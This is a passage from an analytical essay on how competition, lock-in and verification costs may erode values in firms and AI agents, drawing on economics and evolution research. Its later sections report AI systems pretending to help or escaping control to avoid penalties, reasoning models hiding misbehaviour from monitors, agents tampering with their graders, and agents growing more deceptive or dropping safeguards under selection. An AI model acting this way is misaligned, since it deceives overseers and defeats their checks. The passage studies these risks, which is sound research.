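Suppose a design has 60 switches and an uphill path passes through every combination of them. At one step per second, the climb takes 37 billion years. At a billion steps per second it takes 37 years, but adding 30 more switches raises that to about 39 billion. Faster hardware therefore helps very little, because each added switch doubles the length of the path.

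Some of Kaznatcheev's results rest on no unproved assumption. He constructed landscapes without any pair of changes like the insurer's, so each has a single peak. Such a landscape always has a short route to the peak, with no more steps than there are genes. But on the landscapes he constructed, a population that always takes the largest available improvement misses the short route, and the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of genes. On one of them, a population with 120 genes that completed one improvement every second would need more time to reach the peak than has passed since the Big Bang.

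On some landscapes with many peaks, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long, so the population can't reach a peak quickly whichever improvements it picks. Kaznatcheev and Sofia Vazquez Alferez explain in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) that this result also doesn't depend on unproven assumptions.

A broader claim depends on the assumption that FP ≠ PLS. The claim is that no efficient method of any kind, including one that plans or jumps, can find a local peak on every landscape. FP is the class of search problems that a computer can solve in time that grows moderately with their size, and PLS is the class of problems that amount to finding a local peak. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make FP and PLS equal.

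These are all worst-case results, so they show that very hard landscapes exist but not that organisms or firms often face them. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from these results, since nobody knows whether such landscapes are common and the models greatly simplify evolution. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) also finds that adaptation takes exponential time on many theoretical landscapes, even ones with broad slopes toward the target.

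A population on an endless climb never reaches competitive equilibrium, but any of its steps could be the one that removes a costly scruple.

### Lock-in through increasing returns

A change may also bring too little benefit to be worth making until other people make it too. Some products have increasing returns to adoption, meaning each user gains more from them as more people use them. The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a market can lock in to the worse of two such products.

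In an example based on Arthur's, technology A is worth 10 to each user plus 0.1 for every person who uses it. Technology B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for every user. The first customer compares 10.1 with 4.3 and picks A. That makes A more attractive to the next customer, so everyone who follows picks A too. Once there are 100 users, A is worth 20 to each of them, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it. Anyone who switches alone drops from 20 to 4.3, while if 54 or more switch together, each of them gains.

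The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to typewriters of the 1870s. Most offices had QWERTY machines, so typists learned that layout, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who learned it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

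Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak, a naval officer during the war, was probably involved in them. A 1956 government test contradicted the Navy's results. Typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to recover their old speed, and further training then helped QWERTY typists more than Dvorak typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in open competition before 1900.

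The 1956 test also has critics, who accuse the man who ran it of prejudice against Dvorak. David could be right that early events helped decide which layout won, even if Dvorak's is no faster. But QWERTY is weak evidence that markets stay locked in to something much worse than the alternative.

Lock-in is less likely to keep out a much better practice, because somebody can profit by organizing the switch. If a typist loses two weeks of output to retraining, a layout that is 40 percent faster makes up the loss in five weeks, while one that is 5 percent faster takes 40 weeks. Lock-in therefore best protects practices that put their users at only a small disadvantage. It could protect the insurer's honesty rule if, for example, thousands of brokers used software that accepts a policy only with a full list of its gaps.

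### Electric motors and factory buildings

Past investment can delay a change that everybody agrees is an improvement. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

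A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several stories high to keep the machines close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These gains required a new building, new wiring and a new way of organizing work, and each was worth much less without the others.

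Waiting was often sensible. Suppose a new factory costs $8 million and would earn $500,000 a year more than the old one. The return is about 6 percent, so an owner who borrows at 8 percent should keep the old factory. If the old building later needs $5 million of repairs, the new one costs only $3 million extra and the return rises to 17 percent. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

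Investment of this kind can make a company look less productive while it is changing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*. If a company with 100 workers moves ten of them from production to redesigning its processes, its measured output falls by about 10 percent, because the statistics do not count a better process as output. When the new process later raises output, the investment behind it is still uncounted, so measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by about 16 percent.

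The dip is partly a measurement error, but the company does have less to sell while it lasts. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI also tended to lose productivity at first and gain it later, with larger early losses in older firms.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

In the Census Bureau's latest survey figures, 25.0 percent of American businesses use AI and another 28.2 percent expect to within six months, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60 percent. Larger firms are also more likely to use it. In the October 2026 data that Simon Willison charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 percent of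 those with five to nine.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they sample different firms or word the question differently. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, so its earlier, lower figures are not comparable with its later ones.

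Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of users to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to government research that TechInformed describes. Lichtenberg notes that adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

AI use has spread faster than its results. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of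 their organization's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier.

One would expect this if most firms have adopted AI without reorganizing their work, like factories that replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. An employee who writes reports in half the time adds little to profit if the reports then wait a week for approval. About 6 percent of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with large gains from AI, and one difference is that these organizations are more likely to have redesigned their workflows around it. But well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit, so the survey cannot establish that redesign caused the gains. The lack of measured results could also mean that the gains are still small, or that competition has forced firms to pass them on to customers.

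AI also makes some of the complementary changes cheaper. New software was once a slow and expensive part of reorganizing, but nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Rewriting contracts, retraining staff and getting approval from regulators still depend largely on people.

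### Which of these traps foresight would remove

The insurer's local peak would hardly delay an AI agent that can plan. The agent could estimate the effect of making both changes and try them together on a small group of customers, without ever making either change alone. It would need only a reason to suspect that the two changes work better together than separately.

Without such a reason, the search grows quickly with the number of changes that must be made together. A company with 1,000 possible changes has about 500,000 pairs, which would take 500 days to test at 1,000 trials a day. Testing all 166 million sets of three would take about 455 years. Trying complete redesigns at random also soon rarely produces an improvement. After an agent has tested 1,000 unrelated designs, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1 in 1,001.

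A planner that knows how the parts interact can find the best combination far sooner than selection does. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed landscapes in which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Yet each part interacts with only a few others, in a chain-like pattern, and known algorithms can use that pattern to find the highest peak efficiently because they don't have to improve at every step.

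If the interactions are dense or unknown, planning may be no easier than evolving. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* concludes that several theories of how minds make good decisions with little effort only shift the difficult computation to evolution, where it remains just as difficult. An AI agent that faced a problem of this kind would have to settle for a good design rather than the best one, as firms and organisms do. Its rivals would too, so even fierce competition might not bring any of them near an optimum.

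Foresight helps the users of technology A less. Each of them can know that B would be better for everyone and still be right to stay with A. They need to agree to switch together, which AI agents might do more easily than people. An agent could promise to switch if 53 others do, and software could check the promises and carry them all out at once. A company that owned 54 of the agents could order them to switch. Agents could also write programs that translate between A and B, so that users of one keep most of the benefits of the other.

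But a seller can use foresight to create lock-in. If the maker of A knows that early customers decide which product wins, it could give A away until B can no longer catch up, then raise the price. If AI companies plan better than typewriter makers did, they may compete harder for the first users, and markets could lock in sooner.

A planner also cannot avoid the cost of replacing an old factory. It can work out when to rebuild and perhaps borrow to cover the years of lower output, but construction still takes time and the old factory may still be worth keeping. Newcomers have no old factory to write off, so established firms could make the right decision every year and still lose the market to them.

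These differences matter for values that put an agent at a disadvantage. If the insurer stays honest only because deception and one-off sales are each unprofitable on their own, a competent planner will find the profitable combination, since both changes are simple and within the company's control. The honesty rule is safer if abandoning it would require thousands of brokers to replace their software, or a regulator to approve a new kind of policy. Whether an AI system's values could become locked in is a separate question that depends on who can change the system.

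## The cost of checking whether a change or an agent can be trusted

A planner that has found a profitable set of changes still has to decide whether to trust the agents that would carry them out. An agent willing to mislead customers may also mislead the company that runs it, and finding out takes time and money. This verification cost is one of the frictions that weaken premise 4 of the equilibrium argument. But customers face verification costs too, and if they can't tell that a company has dropped a value, they can't respond by switching to a competitor.

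### A decision about a less scrupulous agent

Suppose an insurer handles claims for a group of hospitals. A developer offers it a less scrupulous agent that would save $50,000 on the contract by discouraging patients from appealing. Testing the agent costs $20,000. Even after the tests, there is a 1 percent chance that the agent has an undetected fault, such as falsifying records to meet its targets, that costs the insurer $4 million. That risk costs $40,000 on average, so the insurer expects to lose $10,000 by switching and keeps its scrupulous agent.

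If the tests cost only $5,000, the insurer would expect to gain $5,000 and would switch. It would also switch at the original price of $20,000 if better tests brought the remaining chance of failure below 0.75 percent.

The insurer would also reject a more honest agent that offered the same saving and raised the same doubts. High verification costs protect whatever values the present agents have. Scrupulous agents do have one advantage, because an operator can spend less on checking agents that are unlikely to deceive it.

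Checking also adds the cost of fixing the errors it finds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models workers who can hand tasks to AI but have to redo any task in which they find an error. Suppose a task costs $100 by hand and $5 by AI, the AI gets it wrong 10 percent of the time, and a $30 check finds 80 percent of the errors. Using the AI and checking its work then costs $43 on average, including $8 for redoing tasks. Using the AI without checking costs $5, so a worker who doesn't have to answer for the errors has a good reason not to check.

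### Checking as the scarce input

As AI output gets cheaper, checking could become the main limit on its use. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make measurable work almost free, while people's capacity to check the results will grow slowly or even shrink. Their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i, the costs of automating the work and verifying the result are

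c_A = i/K

c_H = wt/S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI, w is the wage, t is the time before a mistake is discovered, and S is the checkers' experience. Automating a task saves money if its cost, c_A, is less than w. Checking the task is affordable if the cost of checking, c_H, is less than B, the most a company will pay for safety on that task.

The delay t can range from milliseconds, for a programmer learning of some errors, to years, for an investor waiting to find out whether a start-up was a good choice. Catalini and colleagues treat the whole wait as a cost, because somebody remains responsible for the outcome until the result is known.

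Suppose AI can do 40 percent of all tasks for less than the wage, and companies can afford to check half of those. AI then does 20 percent of all tasks without an adequate check. If computing power grows until AI can do every task for less than the wage, and companies can still afford to check only half, the unchecked share rises to 50 percent.

People may also become less able to check, because they gain experience by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If the share falls from 40 to 20 percent and skills fade by 10 percent a year, experience falls from 4 to 2. With a wage of 1 and a budget of 0.5, companies that could afford to check tasks whose results appear within two years can then afford to check only those whose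 results appear within one year. Deliberate practice on simulated cases could make up the difference if someone pays for it.

Hiring the best experts does not always make checking cheaper, because their wages may rise faster than their experience. For example, suppose wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then earns eight times as much, so if they check four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

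This asymmetry follows from assuming that K can grow without limit while S depends on human time. The problem also doesn't apply to every task. Checking a mathematical proof can be far easier than finding it, so people can use an AI's proof without knowing how the AI found it. Honesty toward insurance customers is much harder to check, because deception can stay hidden for years.

AI could also do the checking, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to try this because it is cheap. They warn that a checker built like the agent it checks will miss the same errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 percent of cases and a checker catches 90 percent of errors. If the two fail independently, one case in 1,000 still contains an error. If the checker cannot detect half of the agent's errors and catches 90 percent of the rest, 5.5 cases in 1,000 still contain one, and a second checker with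 the same blind spots would barely lower that number. In their model, Catalini and colleagues assume that AI systems share enough blind spots to make AI checking dangerous, but how many they actually share is an empirical question.

### Who bears the loss

In the model, a high verification cost doesn't stop companies from using AI. They often use it unchecked, because others bear much of the harm. This changes the insurer's decision about the less scrupulous agent. Suppose that without tests the chance of a $4 million failure is 2 percent instead of 1. The expected results are:

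| | Insurer bears the whole loss | Insurer bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after a $20,000 test | −$10,000 | +$20,000 |
| Switch without a test | −$30,000 | +$30,000 |

An insurer that bears the whole loss keeps the scrupulous agent, while one that can leave three-quarters of the loss to patients switches without testing. If tests cost $5,000, the second insurer would test the agent first because that would earn it $35,000, but it would still switch.

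High verification costs therefore protect a value when a company thinking of dropping it would suffer if the new agent went wrong. When outsiders would suffer and cannot see the change, the same costs hide the loss of the value. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make companies pay for more of the harm they cause and so give them a reason to spend more on checks.

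### Values that disappear unseen

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden differences in quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons" with faults that only the seller knows about. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so the good cars leave the market.

Honest insurance could disappear in the same way. Suppose an honest policy is worth $1,000 to a customer and costs $800 to provide, while a policy with hidden gaps is worth $500 and costs $400. If half of the policies are honest and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most $750. Honest insurers then lose at least $50 on every sale and go out of business. Customers pay $500 for the policies that remain, although they would have paid more than $800 for an honest one.

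Honest insurers can cover their costs only if at least 60 percent of policies are honest. When 80 percent are honest and the price is $900, honest insurers earn $100 per policy and deceptive insurers earn $500. So deceptive insurers can expand faster until the honest share falls below 60 percent.

An honest policy is worth $1,000 to a customer and costs $800 to provide, so a reliable check would keep the honest insurers in business if it cost less than the $200 difference. A customer who paid $150 for the check and $800 for the policy would still be $50 better off, but nobody would pay $250 for the check. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar "lemons market for agentic labor" if buyers can't tell carefully checked AI work from careless work.

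### Machines that make too many machines

Unlike used cars, software can help to make more software. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study a market in which machines divide their output between goods for people and copies of themselves. Each machine runs software with a fixed setting, h, which is the number of copies it makes of itself before using its remaining capacity to make goods. Machines last for one period, so a machine with h = 1 just replaces itself. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine receives.

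In an invented example, the electricity supply is fixed and H machines together produce 9H/(H + 1) units. Replacing each machine takes one unit, and people get the rest as goods. Two machines produce 6 units and leave people with 4, the most that any number of machines can leave. Eight machines produce 8 units, all of which go to replacing the machines, so people get nothing.

Ely and Szentes look for competitive equilibria in the economists' sense, where prices clear every market, and ask which of them would survive the arrival of a few machines with different software. The answer depends on what buyers can see:

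- If buyers can see h exactly, there are prices that keep the efficient outcome stable. Machines that make more than one copy sell for nothing, so it does not pay their owners to give them enough electricity to multiply.
- If buyers can see nothing, every machine sells for the same price and receives the same electricity. A machine with h = 1.1 then multiplies by 10 percent each generation, and the efficient outcome collapses.
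- If buyers see h with some random error, however small, the efficient outcome still collapses. The only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make only machines.

The surprising third result depends on small deviations. Suppose the error is never larger than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer toward that limit. Buyers know that an efficient machine will show a reading between 0.9 and 1.1, so they accept any machine in that range. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a reading outside the range 12.5 percent of the time. If buyers destroy all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves an average of 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92 copies, and dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading outside the range only 0.5 percent of the time, so it leaves about 1.005 copies and spreads. Halving a small deviation halves its advantage but divides the risk of detection by four,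 so some deviation is always small enough to succeed.

Better monitoring can still greatly slow the process. An advantage of 0.5 percent takes about 1,900 generations to carry a type from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best deviation would gain only 0.005 percent per generation and would need about 180,000 generations, giving people a long time to notice that they were getting fewer goods.

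The proof also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, machines that make 1.01 copies would have readings outside the range 5 percent of the time and would die out. Buyers in the model believe that all machines are efficient, so they pay full price even for a machine whose reading is near the edge of the range. They might pay less if they knew that some machines were inefficient.

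The model is still a useful warning about gradual loss. A regulator would probably notice if an insurer's agents suddenly stopped telling customers about the gaps in a policy. But if the share of customers they told fell from 80 percent to 79 one year and to 78 the next, each drop could be too small to distinguish from chance.

### Helping people as insurance against shared failures

Checking can also reward good behavior, even when the checks are imperfect. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), AI systems that help people can outgrow systems that don't, because people are more likely to rescue the helpful ones after a disaster. AI systems in the same family share software and hardware, so one fault can stop all of them. OpenAI, for example, reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

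Lo and Zhao call such a family a lineage. In normal times, a copy that helps people gives up a fraction c of its resources and leaves fewer new copies than a selfish one. In each training cycle, a failure hits the whole lineage with probability p. People then restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish copy with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy, s, is 0.5 when people restore copies without regard to how they behaved and 1 when they never make a mistake.

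If every copy is selfish, people restore accurately and the lineage can't repair itself, the first failure destroys it. If every copy is helpful, the lineage survives but pays for its help in every cycle. The lineages that grow fastest in the long run do some of each. When restoration is the only reward for helping, the share of helpful actions that selection favors is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/b)/r

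where r is 2s − 1, a is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and b is the capacity that people add. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. The first part is the value of help as insurance. The second subtracts the protection that selfish copies receive by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that the lineage can provide for itself.

With a 2 percent chance of failure per cycle and a 10 percent cost of helping, the formula gives these shares:

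| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10 percent of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20% | 10% |
| 95 percent | 15% | 4% |
| 90 percent | 8% | 0% |
| 85 percent | 0% | 0% |

The minimum targeting accuracy in this example is about 85.5 percent, even for a lineage that depends on people completely. The limit on autonomy is about 20 percent, meaning that once a lineage can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, selection favors no help at all, even if people's judgments are perfect. Restoration alone can support at most the 20 percent level of help in the first row, which may not be enough. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the human population survives only if at least a third of AI actions are helpful, while selection favors 20 percent.

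An AI lineage can become more autonomous by putting resources into its own repair. If a unit of resources protects the lineage more when used for repair than for helping people, selection switches completely from helping people to self-repair. Autonomy can also rise without any resources going into repair, because if people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share of their help shrinks as the AI population grows.

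Regular rewards work much better than rescue. If people also reward copies in normal times with the same accuracy, selection favors helping all the time as long as the reward times r is at least what a copy gives up to help. At 95 percent accuracy, a copy that gives up 10 percent of its normal resources to help would need a reward worth about 11 percent of them. When nobody can tell helpful copies from selfish ones, selection favors no help at all, however much helping benefits humanity, because every lineage shares the benefit.

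Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody has good estimates of the numbers. The model also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently. If they all behaved alike in each cycle, a mixture would have no advantage, and selection would generally favor either always helping or never helping. The outcome also depends on who does the rescuing. After a real failure, the developer would decide what to restore, and it might choose the agents that earn the most rather than those that treat the public best.

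### Who pays for the checking

Judging AI systems accurately takes effort, and people who make no effort can enjoy most of the benefits. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who check an AI before restoring it and those who restore at random. If both kinds benefit equally from helpful AI, the effort of checking puts the checkers at a disadvantage, and they gradually disappear. Average accuracy then falls until selection no longer favors AI that gives any help.

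Checking can survive if checkers keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people already check. Suppose checkers are right 95 percent of the time and everyone else is right half the time. If AI systems have a reason to help only when people are right at least 85.5 percent of the time on average, about 79 percent of people must check. Below that share, checking brings no private benefit and declines further. An even larger share must check before the private benefit makes up for the effort.

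In the model, people inherit their habits of checking, and selection among them takes generations. Real habits change faster, and real institutions can solve the problem in other ways, such as taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, as many governments do for food and aircraft. Companies are also tempted to leave the checking to others. Catalini and colleagues point out that one company's tests produce tools and knowledge that its rivals can use, so each company tests less than would be best for all of them together.

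Stronger penalties can't fully make up for poor checks. Lo and Zhao compare AI systems that help people, ignore the rules, pretend to help or escape control. In their example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge one in ten helpful systems and one in ten that ignore the rules, and they never penalize systems that pretend or escape. Helping is then the best strategy only if the penalty cuts growth by between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is smaller, systems grow faster by ignoring the rules, and if it is larger, mistaken penalties slow helpful systems so much that pretending works better.

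Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to inspection this way. Lo and Zhao cite work in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

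### Cheaper checks and cheaper deals

Verification is a transaction cost, one of the costs of making and enforcing a deal. Others include finding a partner, negotiating terms and writing a contract. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to greatly reduce all of these costs. An agent can ask a hundred suppliers for quotes at once, read every review and monitor a contract for years. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could bargain their way out of many conflicts if bargaining cost nothing.

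Cheaper checks would remove the obstacle that kept the insurer from adopting the less scrupulous agent. But if agreements between insurers also became cheaper to negotiate and monitor, a negative-sum race would be easier to stop. Suppose ten insurers have all begun to hide the gaps in their policies, and each earns $500,000 a year less than when they all disclosed them. An agreement to disclose would be worth $5 million a year to the group. If negotiating it and monitoring everyone's sales calls cost $6 million a year, the insurers would not make the agreement. If AI reduced that cost to $1 million, they would gain $4 million a year by agreeing.

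Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that AI may make it cheaper to verify quality, detect fraud, monitor compliance and make binding commitments. They regard harm to outsiders as a failure to bargain. If transaction costs were low enough, people harmed by a factory's smoke could pay it to pollute less, or the factory could pay them for the right to pollute. Either way, they would settle on the amount of pollution that gives them the greatest combined benefit.

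This reasoning holds only if everyone affected takes part and knows what is at stake. Suppose hiding the gaps makes every insurer richer at the customers' expense. Easy contracting would then help the insurers agree to keep hiding the gaps, and easy monitoring would help them catch any insurer that told its customers. Customers' agents could offer to pay for disclosure, but each customer would prefer to let the others pay, and customers who had never heard of the gaps would offer nothing. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that information problems can persist when transaction costs are low. Bargaining also gives most weight to those with the most money, who may not value honesty or kindness much.

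Shahidi and colleagues warn that lower costs don't guarantee better markets. Applying for a job has become so easy that many firms report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to have trouble judging how good an AI agent is, partly because developers may tailor agents to do well on published tests. They suggest using trusted agents to interview and test new ones, which could work well if the testers have different weaknesses from the agents they test.

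Much depends on whose checks become easier first. An insurer can read every conversation its agents have and run thousands of tests before it releases a new version, while a customer sees only one conversation. If AI makes the insurer's tests easy while customers still can't see what its agents leave out, the insurer can drop its honesty rule with little risk to itself. Giving regulators and customers' own agents access to the same records would make it much harder to drop the rule unnoticed.

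## Experiments that put language-model agents under competition

Firms and organisms provide only indirect evidence about AI agents. Since 2025, researchers have also made language models compete for simulated customers, voters and contracts. Some experiments select among agents, replacing unsuccessful ones with copies of successful ones. In others, researchers train a model on whatever won, or an agent revises its own instructions after seeing how it did.

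### Selection among arithmetic agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to natural selection. Each run has 20 agents that all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. For 25 rounds, every agent gets the same arithmetic problem, which is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

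Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, the agent pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. Its replacement gets a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

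Claude also does the rewriting, with a general instruction to vary the prompt. Nobody tells the agents the payment rules or how well they are doing, so they cannot plan to exploit the market. The averages over ten runs were:

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
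| Neutral condition | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The neutral condition has no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, two agents chosen at random disappear, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents replace them. Any steady change must come from the rewriting, which the Price equation counts as transmission. Accuracy rose to 67 percent, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, but with only ten runs the rise could be chance.

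The accuracy market ended 27 points above the neutral condition, so rewriting might explain about half of its improvement. Half is probably an overestimate, because the neutral condition replaced agents nearly three times as often. In the token market, selection seems to have worked against the rewriting, and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was linked to answer length, which affected profits. The market did not reward wrong answers themselves. Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it had to work through the steps of a long multiplication in its written answer. Prompts such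 as "Silence is mandatory" saved tokens by removing those steps.

A typical agent at the start spent about 310 units to earn 100, so it went bankrupt within five rounds. Agents with terser prompts lasted longer, and customers paid them even when they made mistakes. If the market had rewarded longer answers, accuracy would probably have risen with length, even though no customer was paying for accuracy.

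Accuracy depends unusually strongly on answer length in arithmetic. An agent with a calculator could give short, correct answers, so charging for tokens would do little harm to its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that selection can destroy a quality it doesn't reward, but not how often the qualities people care about depend on something selection penalizes.

### Training on an audience's choices

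El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The original instructions told the models to stay truthful.

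The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation. Both pairs combine results from different training methods, and the second also combines different models. The results for text feedback, with each model compared only with its own untrained version, were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
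|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation nearly tripled. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran their automated check three times, and in two runs the rates before and after training were identical. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

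The gains in persuasion seem real, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. The side effects depended more on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people with age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still rose, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average.

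El and Zou also had no equivalent of the neutral condition, such as a model trained on randomly chosen messages. Training alone can weaken a model's safeguards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on its own generated data. Some of the harm in El and Zou's results could therefore come from the training, regardless of what the audience preferred.

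### Agents that revise their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer to meet both conditions. Another model plays the client and is given only the bidders' statements, which an auditor model compares with the facts.

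After a session, the agent learns whether it won, reflects on why, and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once. Among six models not explicitly permitted to lie, the average share of contracts won rose from 6 to 37 percent, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48 to 63 percent.

However, the agents already made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions before any revision, and in 94 percent afterwards. Deception rose far less than the win rate, so they may have won mainly by making better offers or arguing more clearly. The figures from before the revision also match those for single-message bids, while the revision followed five-round sessions, so the difference in format might explain part of the improvement.

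Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. Testing that would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers, which the experiment didn't do. The experiment also doesn't test honesty well. When agents were warned not to lie because it would ruin their reputation, Gemini won every contract, but about 40 percent of its turns still contained false claims.

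An agent can also lose a safeguard by revising itself, even without pressure from a rival. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that update their own tools and settings with otherwise similar agents that don't. In one case, the self-updating agent revealed access information that the other kept private. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) finds that agents quickly abandon trained constraints when breaking them repeatedly brings high rewards, and that this behavior can spread between agents through imitation.

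### Selection by alignment tests

Developers also select models by testing them for safety. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this selection in an abstract simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has one value for how good it looks on a test and another for how much good it does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models that score well on the test leave more descendants.

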